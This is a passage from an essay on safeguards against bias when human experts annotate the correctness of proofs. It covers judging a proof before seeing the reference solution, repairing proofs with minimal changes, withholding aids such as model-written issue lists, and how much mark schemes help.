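Some examiners have also questioned whether disagreement should be eliminated. According to the *Review of double marking research* (2014), Stephen Wiseman argued in 1949 that differences between examiners give a "truer 'all round' picture" of a candidate, provided that each examiner is consistent. Several experiments in the 1960s and 1970s supported his case for combining independent marks. His argument applies better to essays, where examiners can reasonably value different qualities, than to the validity of a proof. Independent verdicts on a proof are still useful because two experts who work separately are less likely to make the same mistake.

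### Safeguards for human annotators

The most direct safeguard is to have annotators judge a response before they see the solution:

1. The annotator reads the problem and the response, then records a verdict, the first wrong step if there is one, and the time taken.
2. The annotator opens the reference solution and may change the verdict, with a written reason.
3. The project keeps both verdicts.
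4. If the verdict changed from correct to incorrect, the annotator must name a false or unjustified statement in the response. If they can't, an expert who hasn't seen the reference decides.

None of the annotation projects described earlier worked this way. The procedure would show how often a reference solution helps people find real errors and how often it leads them to reject valid work. It also has drawbacks. The ProcessBench annotators were slow and hesitant before they received solutions, and people who have committed to a verdict may be reluctant to change it, even when the solution exposes a real mistake.

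A project could limit the cost by rechecking only some responses. In the example of 100 proofs, ten chosen at random would include an average of 0.6 of the experts' six mistakes, while the ten that use an alternative method would include all six. Someone would first have to identify those ten, but recognizing that a proof uses a different method is much easier than deciding whether it is valid.

The translators' corrections suggest another safeguard. An expert who hasn't seen the reference could repair a response with as few changes as possible, keeping its method. Other annotators would then compare the response with its repaired version, so the reference for a proof by induction would also use induction. This only works if the argument can be repaired. If the central idea is false, the expert would have to say so and explain why.

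Teams can also withhold an aid where it would compromise a particular test. After several hundred proofs, Dekoninck and colleagues began showing judges a list of possible issues in each proof, written by the model o4-mini. They found no significant change in how often the judges' verdicts agreed with o4-mini's own. This before-and-after check is weaker than random assignment, because the team was adjusting the mix of problems every day. Despite finding no difference, the team withheld the lists in experiments where a model had to pick the best of several proofs. The same precaution would suit reference solutions, which a team could withhold from the experts whose scores it uses to test graders.

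Earlier marks can influence an annotator in the same way as a reference solution. *Examiners' annotations* cites the psychologist Donald Laming's suggestion that other judges' notes on a script sway examiners when the marking scheme leaves them uncertain. A second annotator should therefore not see the first one's labels until both have finished.

More detailed marking schemes are a less promising remedy. AlphaPlus' *Standardisation methods, mark schemes, and their impact on marking reliability* (2014), a review for England's exam regulator, found little detailed research on how schemes affect reliability. It describes markers of a school English test who had four kinds of guidance but were still unsure about key issues. Some authors it reviews recommend stating the principle for giving credit instead of trying to list every possible answer. The milestone schemes described earlier apply a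 similar idea to proofs.
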